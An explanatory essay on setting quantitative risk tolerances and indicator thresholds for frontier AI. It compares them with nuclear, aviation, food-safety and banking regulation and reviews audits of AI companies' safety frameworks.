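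Campos and colleagues suggest three kinds of key control indicator (KCI). Containment indicators measure how hard the model is to steal. Deployment indicators measure how hard it is to misuse, for example by counting the conversations each month in which users get round its safeguards. The third kind is positive evidence that a model will not do harm even though it could. A developer would need this evidence once a model is so capable that tests can no longer show it is unable to do harm. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that in early 2025 nobody had a method for producing strong evidence of this for language models.

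One proposal is for developers to do most of the work of turning a risk tolerance into test thresholds before the final training run. They would use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources that went into it, to predict which thresholds the new model will cross. During training, they would measure the indicators and look for dangers that the risk model missed. For instance, a developer might have assumed that an AI model could help build a weapon only with what it learned in training, then discover that it can help after reading long documents that a user supplies. The developer would then have to change the risk model and its thresholds.

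If a model reaches a key risk indicator (KRI) threshold and the safeguards cannot reach the matching key control indicator (KCI) threshold, the developer must pause development until they can.

### Why two of the quantities fix the third

A developer with a risk model can choose any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold, then calculate the third. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a collection of hacking tasks, must maintain "security level 3", a grade of protection against theft, to keep the yearly risk of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1%. (They write "damages below $500M", but they must mean above.) They add in a footnote that such links are still hard to establish with current methods.

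They don't give the calculation behind those figures, so here is an invented example with simple numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) provides the structure. It breaks cyber risk down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.

Suppose the tolerance is a 1% chance per year of a cyberattack that costs at least $500 million and that attackers carried out with a certain company's AI model. Attackers make 20 serious attempts a year. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt causes such a loss if nothing stops it, and *s* the share of attempts that the company's safeguards stop. If the attempts are independent, the yearly chance of at least one such loss is

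1 − (1 − *p* × (1 − *s*))²⁰,

which is close to 20 × *p* × (1 − *s*) when the result is small. Setting that equal to the tolerance *T* gives the share the safeguards must stop:

*s* = 1 − *T* / (20 × *p*).

The company's experts estimate *p* at three benchmark scores, and the company calculates *s* for its own tolerance and for one that is ten times stricter. All the figures are invented.

| Benchmark score | Chance of the loss per attempt (*p*) | Yearly chance without safeguards | Share to stop if the tolerance is 1% | Share to stop if the tolerance is 0.1% |
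|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.05% | 1.0% | About 0% | About 90% |
| 60% | 0.2% | 3.9% | About 75% | About 97.5% |
| 80% | 1% | 18.2% | About 95% | About 99.5% |

The company has to pick one of the last two columns before it can decide what to do about a score of 60%. Its safeguards can miss one attempt in four if its tolerance is 1%, but only one in forty if its tolerance is 0.1%.

The company can also start from its safeguards and calculate how capable the model can be allowed to become. Campos and colleagues think developers are usually limited by their safeguards, because few exist against the worst risks, and capabilities are the main thing left to adjust. Suppose the best safeguards the company knows how to build stop 90% of attempts. With a tolerance of 1%, *p* can rise to 0.5%. If *p* grows by a steady factor between the scores in the table, it reaches 0.5% at a score of about 71%,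 and development has to stop there until the safeguards improve. With a tolerance of 0.1%, development has to stop at a score of 40%.

Finally, suppose the company has published only the two thresholds, promising that a model scoring 80% will have safeguards that stop 90% of attempts. By its own experts' estimates, that leaves a yearly chance of about 2%. The company is therefore accepting twice the risk that a 1% tolerance would allow, though it may never have discussed the 2% figure.

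### What the calculation depends on

The safeguards in this example stop a share of *attempts*, but companies find it easier to measure the share of harmful *requests* that a filter blocks. These shares can be very different. A filter that blocks 95% of harmful requests would stop only about 60% of attackers who try ten phrasings of a request and need a single answer, assuming each try is independent. The KCI therefore needs a risk model, as the KRI does.

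The calculation also assumes that attackers give up when the safeguards stop them, but they might carry on without the AI model. Murray and colleagues therefore first estimate a baseline, the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, and then estimate how much the AI model adds. If each attempt has a 0.02% chance of causing the loss without the model's help, twenty attempts a year carry a 0.4% risk whatever the company does.

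If the tolerance covers attacks by these people with or without the model, then at a score of 60% the safeguards must stop about 83% of attempts to meet a limit of 1%, up from 75%. No safeguard on the model could meet a limit of 0.1%, just as no siren level could bring the town's risk below 0.4%. But the company could limit the *increase* in risk to 0.1 percentage points by stopping about 97% of attempts. Koessler and colleagues' template for a risk threshold applies to such an increase. A tolerance should specify whether it limits the total risk or the increase, since a company may be able to meet the same number only for the increase.

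A company also has to choose how much of its tolerance to use on cyberattacks. Campos and colleagues compare a tolerance to a budget that developers may "spend" on different capabilities. A company that cares most about coding might give cyber risk a larger share and keep its models weaker at biology. Suppose the company in the example has a 1% tolerance for all its risks combined and gives half of it to cyberattacks. At a score of 60%, its safeguards must then stop 87.5% of attempts instead of 75%.

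The budget helps a company avoid limiting each risk while ignoring the total, but it does not limit the total across companies. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. If five companies each created an independent 1% yearly risk of harm, society would face a 4.9% yearly chance of at least one of those harms. Somebody would have to divide the budget among the companies, which a developer setting its own tolerance cannot easily do. It is also unclear how to divide one budget between lost money and lost lives, so separate tolerances may be easier to defend.

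Murray and colleagues note that a capability may fall below the level of concern on its own but exceed it when combined with another. A model that writes convincing phishing emails and also finds software flaws may help an attacker through two successive steps, so a company that tests each skill against its own threshold could miss the danger.

### Whether anyone can estimate the risk well enough

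The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues for relying on capability thresholds because AI risks are hard to estimate well. Its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) accepts that risk thresholds are linked most directly to effects on society, but describes them as hard to implement at present. Aviation regulators can set a limit on catastrophic failures because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. AI has little history to draw on and may fail in new ways, and its effects depend heavily on how people and institutions respond to it.

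The Forum adds that setting a risk threshold requires difficult discussions about values, which should involve many parties. It regards capability thresholds as an "effective compromise" because developers can measure capabilities more easily than risk, and capabilities are more closely linked to harm than computing power is. It acknowledges that capability thresholds alone can fail to account for how people will use a system after release. It expects risk thresholds to offer a more direct basis for decisions if reliable methods of estimating risk become available.

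The invented example shows how serious the problem of estimation is. At a score of 60%, the experts put the chance of a loss per attempt at 0.2%. With a tolerance of 1%, the company would need no safeguards if the true figure were five times lower, but would need to stop 95% of attempts if it were five times higher. An error of that size would not be surprising for an event that has never happened.

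But a company that declines to state a tolerance still accepts some level of risk. Koessler and colleagues make this point about risk thresholds in general, noting that developers already make such decisions implicitly. Campos and colleagues say that developers set their tolerance through their choice of safeguards, and that most outsiders can't work out the tolerance from that choice. The company that promised to stop 90% of attempts at a score of 80% is an example. An outsider who thought the chance per attempt at that score was 0.2% instead of 1% would put the remaining risk at 0.4% a year instead of 2%. The outsider can't tell whether the company tolerates a high risk or believes the chance per attempt is low.

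Estimating risk is still difficult when a company uses a capability threshold. Someone has to decide which capability is too dangerous and how strong the safeguards should be, and both decisions depend on how likely harm is. The brief describes thresholds as setting "clear boundaries for acceptable levels of risk", but a capability threshold can do that only if someone has at least a rough idea of the risk on each side of it.

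The Forum's position is stronger when the danger is so large that rough estimates are enough. At a score of 80%, suppose again that the chance of a loss per attempt could be five times higher or lower than the experts' 1%. Without safeguards, the yearly risk would be between 4% and 64%. Everyone with a tolerance of 1% can therefore agree that the model needs safeguards without first settling the estimate. They do need to settle it to decide how good the safeguards must be, because the share of attempts that safeguards must stop ranges from 75% to 99%. A capability threshold can therefore work reasonably well as a signal that safeguards are needed, but it is much less useful for judging when they are good enough.

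The brief also mentions "outcome-based" thresholds, which Meta had just adopted. A developer using them names outcomes it considers intolerable, describes how someone could use a model to cause them, and tests whether the model would uniquely enable that. This specifies the severity of the harm and the route to it, which is a good part of a risk model, but it still needs a probability to count as a tolerance in the sense used here.

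When the estimate is uncertain, the company should account for the range of plausible values rather than rely on the middle one. Suppose it thinks that at a score of 60% the chance per attempt is equally likely to be 0.04%, 0.2% or 1%. The yearly risk without safeguards would be 0.8%, 3.9% or 18.2%, which averages 7.6%, almost twice the middle figure. To bring the average down to 1%, the safeguards would have to stop about 88% of attempts instead of 75%. Uncertainty this wide calls for stricter safeguards because the high estimate raises the average risk much more than the low estimate reduces it.

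To account for uncertainty, Murray and colleagues ask experts for a range as well as a most likely value for each step, then draw thousands of random combinations from those ranges to see how widely the final risk varies. They say the result could support a claim such as 90% confidence that a model with a certain score will cause more than $1 billion of expected damage a year. That confidence is only as reliable as the experts' ranges, and people who know little about a subject often give ranges that are too narrow.

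A company that must stop when its own risk estimate exceeds its own tolerance has an incentive to estimate low. Touzet and colleagues sketch an arrangement in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with a tolerance set in advance. They say that validated links between laboratory tests and real harm still need to be established, so for now the auditors would mostly be checking expert judgement.

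Murray and colleagues argue that numbers at least make that judgement easier to correct. If a risk model predicts that cyber damage will rise tenfold and yearly damage hardly changes, its makers know they should look for a mistake, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage is hard to prove wrong. This works better for common harms than for rare ones. If the yearly chance of a $500 million loss is 1%, the chance of ten years without one is 90%, and if the yearly chance is 5%, it is still 60%. A decade without such a loss would therefore give the company little evidence about which figure is right. It would learn more by checking the earlier steps in the model, such as how many serious attempts attackers make and how many the safeguards stop.

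## How nuclear power, aviation, food safety and banking have handled the two

Regulators of older industries have also had to limit disasters that are too rare to estimate their frequency by counting them. The US nuclear regulator chose a tolerance and then worked out which measurements were consistent with it. American food law instead used a laboratory result in place of a tolerance. JPMorgan's traders got back under a risk limit by changing how they calculated the risk.

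### Nuclear power

US law requires nuclear plants to give the public "adequate protection", and Congress left the regulator to decide what that meant. For two decades the regulator relied on cautious engineering rules without calculating how much risk remained in plants that met them. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), no method for calculating that risk existed until 1975.

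The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 pushed the NRC to set explicit goals. Its advisory committee drafted the first set in 1980 and considered choosing the limits mainly a social and political task. For each kind of risk, it proposed an unacceptable level and a lower level to aim for. It compared nuclear power with coal, whose pollution would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people per 10 billion kilowatt-hours. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, the committee set the unacceptable level at 10 delayed cancer deaths and the goal at 2. It also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once.

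The NRC adopted its final goals in 1986. They say that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to life and health, and two numerical objectives make this more precise:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
- For people living within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

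Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 converts these into yearly risk limits of 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

Both objectives are about deaths, and neither limits the chance that an accident will make a region uninhabitable. In 1997, NRC staff cited Chernobyl as evidence of how serious that could be. In 2000, the staff advised against a numerical goal for contaminated land because they could not predict contamination well enough. They proposed a sentence about the environment instead, but the commissioners declined to issue a revised policy.

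Engineers can't check a component such as a pump against a limit on neighbours' cancer risk, so the NRC also needed limits on events inside the plant. It first suggested that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. The staff spent years trying to define a "large release". In 1993 they concluded that any definition, combined with that frequency, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the NRC gave up the attempt. Such a limit would have held plants to a far lower risk tolerance than the health objectives set, although nobody had openly chosen it. The NRC's advisers had warned against a surrogate limit so strict that it amounted to a new policy.

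Two other surrogates remained in use. In 1990 the commissioners endorsed a benchmark of less than 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and breaks down. In 1997 the staff proposed 1 in 100,000 a year for a large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactivity before people nearby have evacuated. They had estimated from existing plant studies that this would satisfy the objective for prompt deaths. The release benchmark matches that objective if such a release would kill about 5% of the people living within a mile, since 5% of 1 in 100,000 is 1 in 2 million, the objective's limit.

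The core damage benchmark applies to each reactor separately, so it doesn't limit the combined risk from all of them. If each of the 95 operating US reactors had exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year, and their risks were independent, the country would have about a 0.9% chance of at least one core damage accident each year, or 32% over 40 years. The health objectives don't limit the combined risk either, because they concern the risk to an individual living near a plant.

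The NRC has never turned its safety goals into licensing limits. In 1990, the commissioners thought risk estimates were still too uncertain for that. They told staff to use the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough. The policy statement has not changed since 1986.

### From a safety goal to a colour

Since 2000 the NRC has supervised plants through its Reactor Oversight Process, which combines inspections with indicators that plant owners report. One indicator is based on the number of unplanned scrams, or sudden reactor shutdowns, over the past four quarters. The NRC divides this number by the hours the reactor was running and multiplies by 7,000, roughly a year's operation. A reactor with four scrams in 6,500 hours scores 4.3. The NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone* sets the colour bands for these scores, and *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators*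 (2024) explains how NRC staff chose the boundaries.

| Scrams per 7,000 hours | Colour | Why the band starts there | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | Green | Normal performance | The owner corrects any problems |
| Above 3 | White | About 95% of plants had stayed at or below 3 | The NRC may increase oversight |
| Above 6 | Yellow | Yearly chance of core damage rises by 1 in 100,000 | The NRC must take specific action |
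| Above 25 | Red | Yearly chance of core damage rises by 1 in 10,000 | The NRC considers the loss of safety margin unacceptable |

Analysts found the yellow and red boundaries using computer models of accidents at 13 plants and results that the industry supplied from 12 more. They increased the scram rate in the models and calculated how much the chance of core damage rose. The NRC thus derived these key risk indicator thresholds from a risk model, and its staff can recalculate them if the model changes.

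The staff still had to decide how large an increase in risk should count as yellow or red. They took the yellow figure from the NRC's rules on permanent changes to a plant, which generally do not allow a change that would raise the yearly chance of core damage by more than 1 in 100,000. They reasoned that an uncorrected decline in performance would have the same effect as a permanent change. For red, they chose an increase ten times larger, which by itself would equal the whole core damage benchmark. NRC staff acknowledge that regulations do not clearly define unacceptable risk in numerical terms, and they maintain that a red plant would still have some margin before it posed an undue risk to the public.

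The NRC connects scrams to core damage, and core damage to the risk of death for people living nearby. A score of 4.3 is rated white because it is outside the industry's normal range, even though it is below the level that the NRC linked to a 1 in 100,000 increase in the risk of core damage.

Some indicators have no yellow or red band because the staff had no basis for saying how much risk a given value represented. For example, they set only a white boundary for unplanned changes in a reactor's power, using the industry average plus one standard deviation. This measure had been a useful early warning of declining plants.

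Other indicators are key control indicators, like the crew drills in the town. A plant keeps its green rating if at least 80% of its key emergency staff take part in drills and they get at least 90% of the most important tasks right. There was no historical record on which to base the 80% figure, and some inspectors thought it too generous to be meaningful.

NRC staff checked an early set of indicators against 17 plants that the agency had already rated. The indicators generally distinguished the best plants from the worst but were less good at identifying average ones. Some plants had poor ratings because of design problems that no indicator measured, which is one reason the NRC also needs inspectors.

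People in the nuclear industry worried that counting scrams, or rapid reactor shutdowns, could discourage operators from shutting down a reactor when they should. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tested a replacement indicator for six months but kept the original because the replacement would probably miss some scrams.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) criticized the risk models by comparing Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same owner and reactor design. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely to have an accident, then revised the figure to twice as likely. Such large corrections are a good reason for the NRC not to license a plant on its calculated risk alone. They also cast doubt on the scram boundaries, which are the same for every plant even though the risk from a given number of scrams varies considerably between plants.

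Ninety of the 95 reactors were in the top performance category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. This suggests that few had problems by the NRC's standards, but it doesn't measure how safe they are. The green boundary for scrams, for instance, was originally set at a level that 95% of plants could meet.

In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved changes that, with other measures, reduce routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the reduction by citing 25 years of improving performance and inspections that found very little. Critics quoted in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026) fear that plants will police themselves. One NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant problems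 that the plants had missed. The NRC can cut inspections without changing its safety goals, but it will have less evidence about whether plants meet them.

The NRC has also made risk calculations more central for new types of reactor. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that companies using a new optional licensing route propose their own risk measures and performance objectives. A company that drafts both its risk estimate and the standard for judging it could make its design look acceptable by adjusting either one, so a lot will depend on how closely the NRC examines each.

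### Aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires each "failure condition" that could cause a catastrophe on a large airliner to be "extremely improbable". Its guidance interprets this as an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. This is the figure usually given for aviation, and it applies to each way the aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe, not to crashes overall. The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

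The European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains where the number came from in its guidance on the equivalent European rule. Historically, operational and airframe-related causes led to about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they limited serious accidents from system failures to one per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, a figure the agency acknowledges is arbitrary. Dividing the limit equally among these conditions gave one in a billion per flight hour for each.

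A company would need to budget in the same way if it divided one tolerance among several dangerous AI capabilities. The aviation budget depends on the assumed number of failure conditions. If an aircraft had 300 of them, each exactly at the limit, system failures could cause a serious accident every 3.3 million hours.

Nobody can test an aircraft for long enough to confirm a failure rate of one per billion flight hours. Even with no failures, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours of testing to be 95% confident that the true rate was below that limit. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that long.

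Manufacturers therefore estimate the risk to the whole aircraft from the failure rates of its parts. They list what each system does, ask what would happen if it failed, and classify the consequences by severity. A "major" failure condition may have a probability of up to about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, a "hazardous" one 1 in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one 1 in a billion. Engineers then use fault trees to work out which combinations of broken parts could produce each condition, and estimate its probability using failure rates from tests and service.

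Suppose an aircraft loses control only if two computers fail in the same hour, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in that hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10 billion, which is within the limit of 1 in 1 billion. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables both computers, such as a fire or a shared power supply, the chance rises to about 1 in 10 million, 100 times the limit. Engineers therefore spend much of their effort looking for shared causes, because missing one can make the calculated risk far too low.

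Software risk is harder to measure because software doesn't wear out at a measurable rate. A programming mistake is present from the start and causes a failure when particular circumstances arise. Two NASA researchers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued in 1993 that testing could not establish the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Running several independently written programs didn't solve the problem, since nobody could show that their mistakes would be independent. Regulators require more demanding development, review and testing for software whose failure would be more severe, but they don't ask for a failure probability. The evidence they receive is therefore mostly about how carefully people built the software.

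The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a wrong assumption early in this process can weaken the later steps. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down, as "major" in normal flight, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. The limit for "major" failures is 10,000 times looser than the one-in-a-billion limit, which therefore did not apply. In two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people, a faulty sensor reading set off the software repeatedly while the crews were also dealing with other alerts.

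### Food safety

The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a food additive found to induce cancer in people or animals. The clause sets no threshold for dose, probability or expected number of cancers. A positive result in a suitable animal study is enough to bar an additive, however small the risk to someone eating the food.

There were reasonable arguments for a flat ban in 1958. Scientists had no accepted way to estimate the cancer risk from a very small dose, and a ban gave manufacturers little room to lobby for a generous estimate. But Congress had assumed that people could tell whether a substance was in food at all, and the answer changed as chemists learned to detect ever smaller traces.

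The problem was clearest with drugs for farm animals. In 1962 Congress allowed farmers to use drugs that could cause cancer, as long as government-approved tests found no residue in the meat. The amount of a drug that could legally remain in meat therefore depended on how sensitive the tests were.

Suppose that a lifetime of eating meat with 10 parts per billion of a drug carries a one-in-a-million risk of cancer, and that risk is proportional to dose. If the law bans any detectable residue, a laboratory that can detect only 100 parts per billion will pass meat containing 50, which carries a risk of 5 in a million. Twenty years later, a laboratory that can detect 0.1 parts per billion will reject meat containing 1 part per billion, although the risk is only 1 in 10 million. With no change in its wording, the law now forbids a risk fifty times smaller than one it used to allow.

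The FDA needed to say how sensitive a test had to be. In 1973 it proposed that a test should be able to detect any residue with a lifetime cancer risk above 1 in 100 million, a figure two statisticians had used in 1961 as an example of virtual safety. In 1977 it changed this to 1 in a million because it had decided that the stricter limit would restrict drugs without much benefit to health. A legal challenge delayed the rule, but the FDA kept the figure when it completed the rule in 1987.

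Under the FDA's method, scientists give animals high doses of a drug, estimate how the cancer risk falls at lower doses, and find the dose at which the lifetime risk is 1 in a million. They convert this dose into a concentration in meat by assuming how much meat people eat. The company must then provide a test that can detect the drug at that concentration. The FDA thus chose a tolerance first and required a test sensitive enough for it, while under the 1962 wording the tolerance had depended on how sensitive the test was.

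The FDA had less freedom with colour additives, for which Congress had passed a similar ban in 1960. In 1986 it approved two dyes for drugs and cosmetics, although both had caused cancer in animals, because it considered the risks trivial. It estimated the lifetime risk at no more than 1 in 9 million for one dye and 1 in 19 billion for the other. A federal appeals court ruled in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) that the law allowed no exception for trivial risks. Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause in 1996, but the ban on additives remains. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food because it caused cancer in male rats, though it said the mechanism does not occur in humans.

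The FDA's limit is numerically much lower than the NRC's. The NRC's cancer risk of 1 in 500,000 a year adds up to about 140 in a million over 70 years, compared with the FDA's 1 in a million. However, the FDA applies its limit to one drug residue and deliberately estimates the risk on the high side, while the NRC applies its objective to a whole power plant and uses average estimates. Anyone borrowing a number from another industry would need to know what it covers and how cautiously that industry estimates the risk.

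### Banking

Banks limit their trading risk with a measure called value at risk (VaR). A bank with a daily VaR of $95 million at 95% confidence expects to lose less than that on 95 trading days out of 100. It expects to lose more on about one trading day a month, but VaR does not measure how much more. Two portfolios can have the same VaR even if one might lose $100 million on a bad day and the other $5 billion.

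Value at risk (VaR) is closer to a statement of risk than a scram count is, since it includes both a probability and an amount of money. But it is still the output of a model, so a bank that limits its VaR has to decide who may change that model.

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office in London held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how the office exceeded its own VaR limit of $95 million in January 2012 and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million for four days in a row. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved temporarily raising the bank's limit to $140 million. At the end of the month, the office adopted a new VaR model, which cut the portfolio's reported VaR by about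 half and ended the breach.

The office then bought more, and the portfolio's nominal size grew from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion at the end of March. In April the bank reported an average VaR of $67 million for the office in the first quarter. In May it replaced the new model with the old one and corrected the figure to $129 million. The portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year.

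A bank can have legitimate reasons to replace a risk model. Work on this one had begun in 2011, and its developer believed that the old model overstated the risk. But JPMorgan's own investigation found that staff ran the new model through spreadsheets, copying in data by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made prices seem less volatile than they were. The bank's model reviewers knew of some weaknesses when they approved the model, and the traders who wanted it were over their limit at the time.

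The town's engineer also changed a risk estimate, but did so because the new embankment had made the river rise faster. JPMorgan's portfolio was no safer on the day its reported VaR fell. Judging by the two first-quarter averages, a limit of $95 million under the new model allowed about as much risk as a limit of $183 million under the old one. The bank had nearly doubled its risk tolerance in practice without anyone having to propose a higher limit.

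Other indicators had been more alarming. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. In February, another of the bank's measures indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and a risk manager in the office dismissed the result as "garbage". The estimate was very close to the actual loss, though one match doesn't show that the measure was generally accurate.

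The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the world's major economies, published its *Principles for an Effective Risk Appetite Framework* in November 2013. The document distinguishes the risk a bank can bear from the smaller amount it is willing to take. The bank's board of directors approves that smaller amount in a written statement, and management divides it into measurable limits for each part of the business. Banks should not simply copy their limits from competitors or from the regulatory minimum. The chief risk officer monitors the limits independently of the traders and reports breaches, and internal auditors check whether the framework works.

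Under this arrangement, the investment office could still have had a VaR limit, but after a breach its managers should have reduced the risk or openly asked for permission to take more. The principles alone would not have caught the spreadsheet error. A sensible addition would be to run the old and new models on the same portfolio and recalculate the limit before switching. If the new model produced figures about half as large, the bank would reduce the limit from $95 million to about $49 million until someone with the authority to accept more risk decided otherwise.

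The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, also decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall in its rules on how much capital banks must hold against trading losses. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst days, so it would distinguish the portfolio that might lose $100 million from the one that might lose $5 billion. It still depends on a model, and traders would have the same incentive to prefer one that understates their risk.

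### How far the methods carry over to AI

Campos and colleagues want regulators to set tolerances for AI as they do for aircraft. Some institutions in the older industries have set a tolerance, derived measurable limits from it and kept the two distinct for decades. This approach has also failed in specific ways, and an AI developer could repeat most of those failures without having comparable data. For example, a company that exceeded its limit on cyber risk could lower its estimate of how many attacks succeed, much as JPMorgan lowered its VaR.

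An AI developer may not be able to calculate its risk as well as an aircraft manufacturer can. As the Frontier Model Forum pointed out, AI has little history to draw on. Even a long record doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. A bank can compare its VaR with about 250 trading days every year, and JPMorgan still got its VaR badly wrong. AI models also change every few months, and unlike mechanical wear, misuse involves people deliberately looking for ways round a model's safeguards.

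Aircraft software is probably the closest comparison to AI, because its failures also come from design and are hard to express as a rate. Aviation regulators accept evidence of careful development in place of a probability. But aircraft engineers can write down what their software is supposed to do and check the code against it line by line. Developers of large AI models can't yet do this, because the models' behaviour comes from training and nobody can determine it by reading the billions of numbers that training produces.

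## What AI companies' safety frameworks say

AI companies mostly set their own rules in their frontier safety frameworks, whereas aircraft manufacturers have to satisfy a regulator that they developed their software carefully enough. By the end of 2025, twelve AI companies had published a framework, and none had stated what probability of disaster it would accept.

### An audit of twelve frameworks

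The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an audit by SaferAI, the organisation where Campos, Papadatos and Murray work. Its researchers scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. A company got 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject and 100% if its commitment was exemplary. Companies lost marks for saying they "may" do something rather than that they will. The researchers then averaged the scores, weighting each criterion by importance.

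Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A framework that combined the best provision any company had made on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. Copying would help least with analysing and evaluating risk, where the combined framework would score 39%. SaferAI suggests that companies can adopt risk committees and audits from banking, but that good methods of setting tolerances and estimating risk for AI may not exist yet.

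Meta scored highest on stating a risk tolerance, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, at 13%. Most companies describe in words the harms they want to prevent, and a few put figures on them. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as at least thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. But no company combines a severity with a probability. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI would release a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing severe harm, or only one with a 1 in 100,000 chance.

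SaferAI looked for a risk tolerance expressed as probability multiplied by severity, but no company had published one. No company had published a limit on the probability of a loss of at least a stated size, either.

Most of the indicators were vague too. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantifying their key risk indicator (KRI) thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". OpenAI gave one of the few numbers. Its highest threshold for AI self-improvement is a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This threshold is fairly precise, but it doesn't indicate how likely a disaster would be at that speed.

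SaferAI also reports that no company set a measurable limit on how often its safeguards against misuse may fail. SaferAI seems to have overlooked xAI, which had promised that its model would answer certain dangerous questions less than 1 time in 20.

There are other reasons to treat the scores with care. SaferAI applied its own criteria, which come from the scheme that Campos and colleagues proposed, so a company that manages risk well in some other way would lose marks. SaferAI discloses that it also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scoring involves judgement, because the line between a "partially addressed" criterion (25%) and a "moderately addressed" one (50%) isn't sharp. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this audit, but another set of ratings, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

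The audit scores companies' published commitments rather than their conduct. A company with strong internal practices would score badly if its public document was short. A company could also score well while breaking its promises. xAI, for instance, had committed to share its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. The scores also don't measure whether a commitment is adequate, so a company could score highly for a clear capability threshold that was too high to catch a dangerous model.

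These problems make the ranking unreliable, especially in the middle, where several companies are within a few points of each other. They matter much less for the finding about tolerances, because checking whether a document contains a probability of harm takes hardly any judgement.

### Reading a capability threshold as a tolerance

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, also compared the frameworks, in a table that lists the same Anthropic thresholds as both a risk tolerance and key risk indicators. These are the capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for automated AI research. Under the heading "Setting a Risk Tolerance", the table describes them as "the upper bound of risk that Anthropic considers acceptable to manage" under existing safeguards.

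The risk a model creates can change while a company's capability threshold stays the same. In the invented cyber example, a model that scored 60% on a benchmark created a 3.9% yearly risk of a $500 million loss without safeguards, assuming attackers made 20 attempts a year. If they made 40, the risk would be 7.7%. A company with its threshold at 60% would have the same policy, but the supposed upper bound on its risk would have nearly doubled.

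Anthropic describes a capability threshold as the point at which it has to upgrade its protections. Once it has done so, it can release a model that has crossed the threshold, so Anthropic also doesn't treat the threshold as the most risk it will accept.

The institute's reading has some merit because it refers to *existing* safeguards. A company that accepts its present protections just below a threshold, but not just above it, has implicitly accepted the risk just below. But outsiders cannot tell how large that risk is, and perhaps the company cannot either. The institute quotes Anthropic as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", as one would expect if a company had picked an indicator value without deriving it from a tolerance. Anthropic kept a more specific list of worrying CBRN capabilities but shared it only with selected organisations.

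The table lists capability thresholds in the same place for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, helps explain why. It found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies. If a form asks for a risk tolerance, a capability threshold is the closest thing to it in most frameworks.

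### What had changed by July 2026

The institute also grades companies twice a year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, used seven outside reviewers and evidence up to 3 June. Comparing it with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from December, gives these grades for safety frameworks:

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
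| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
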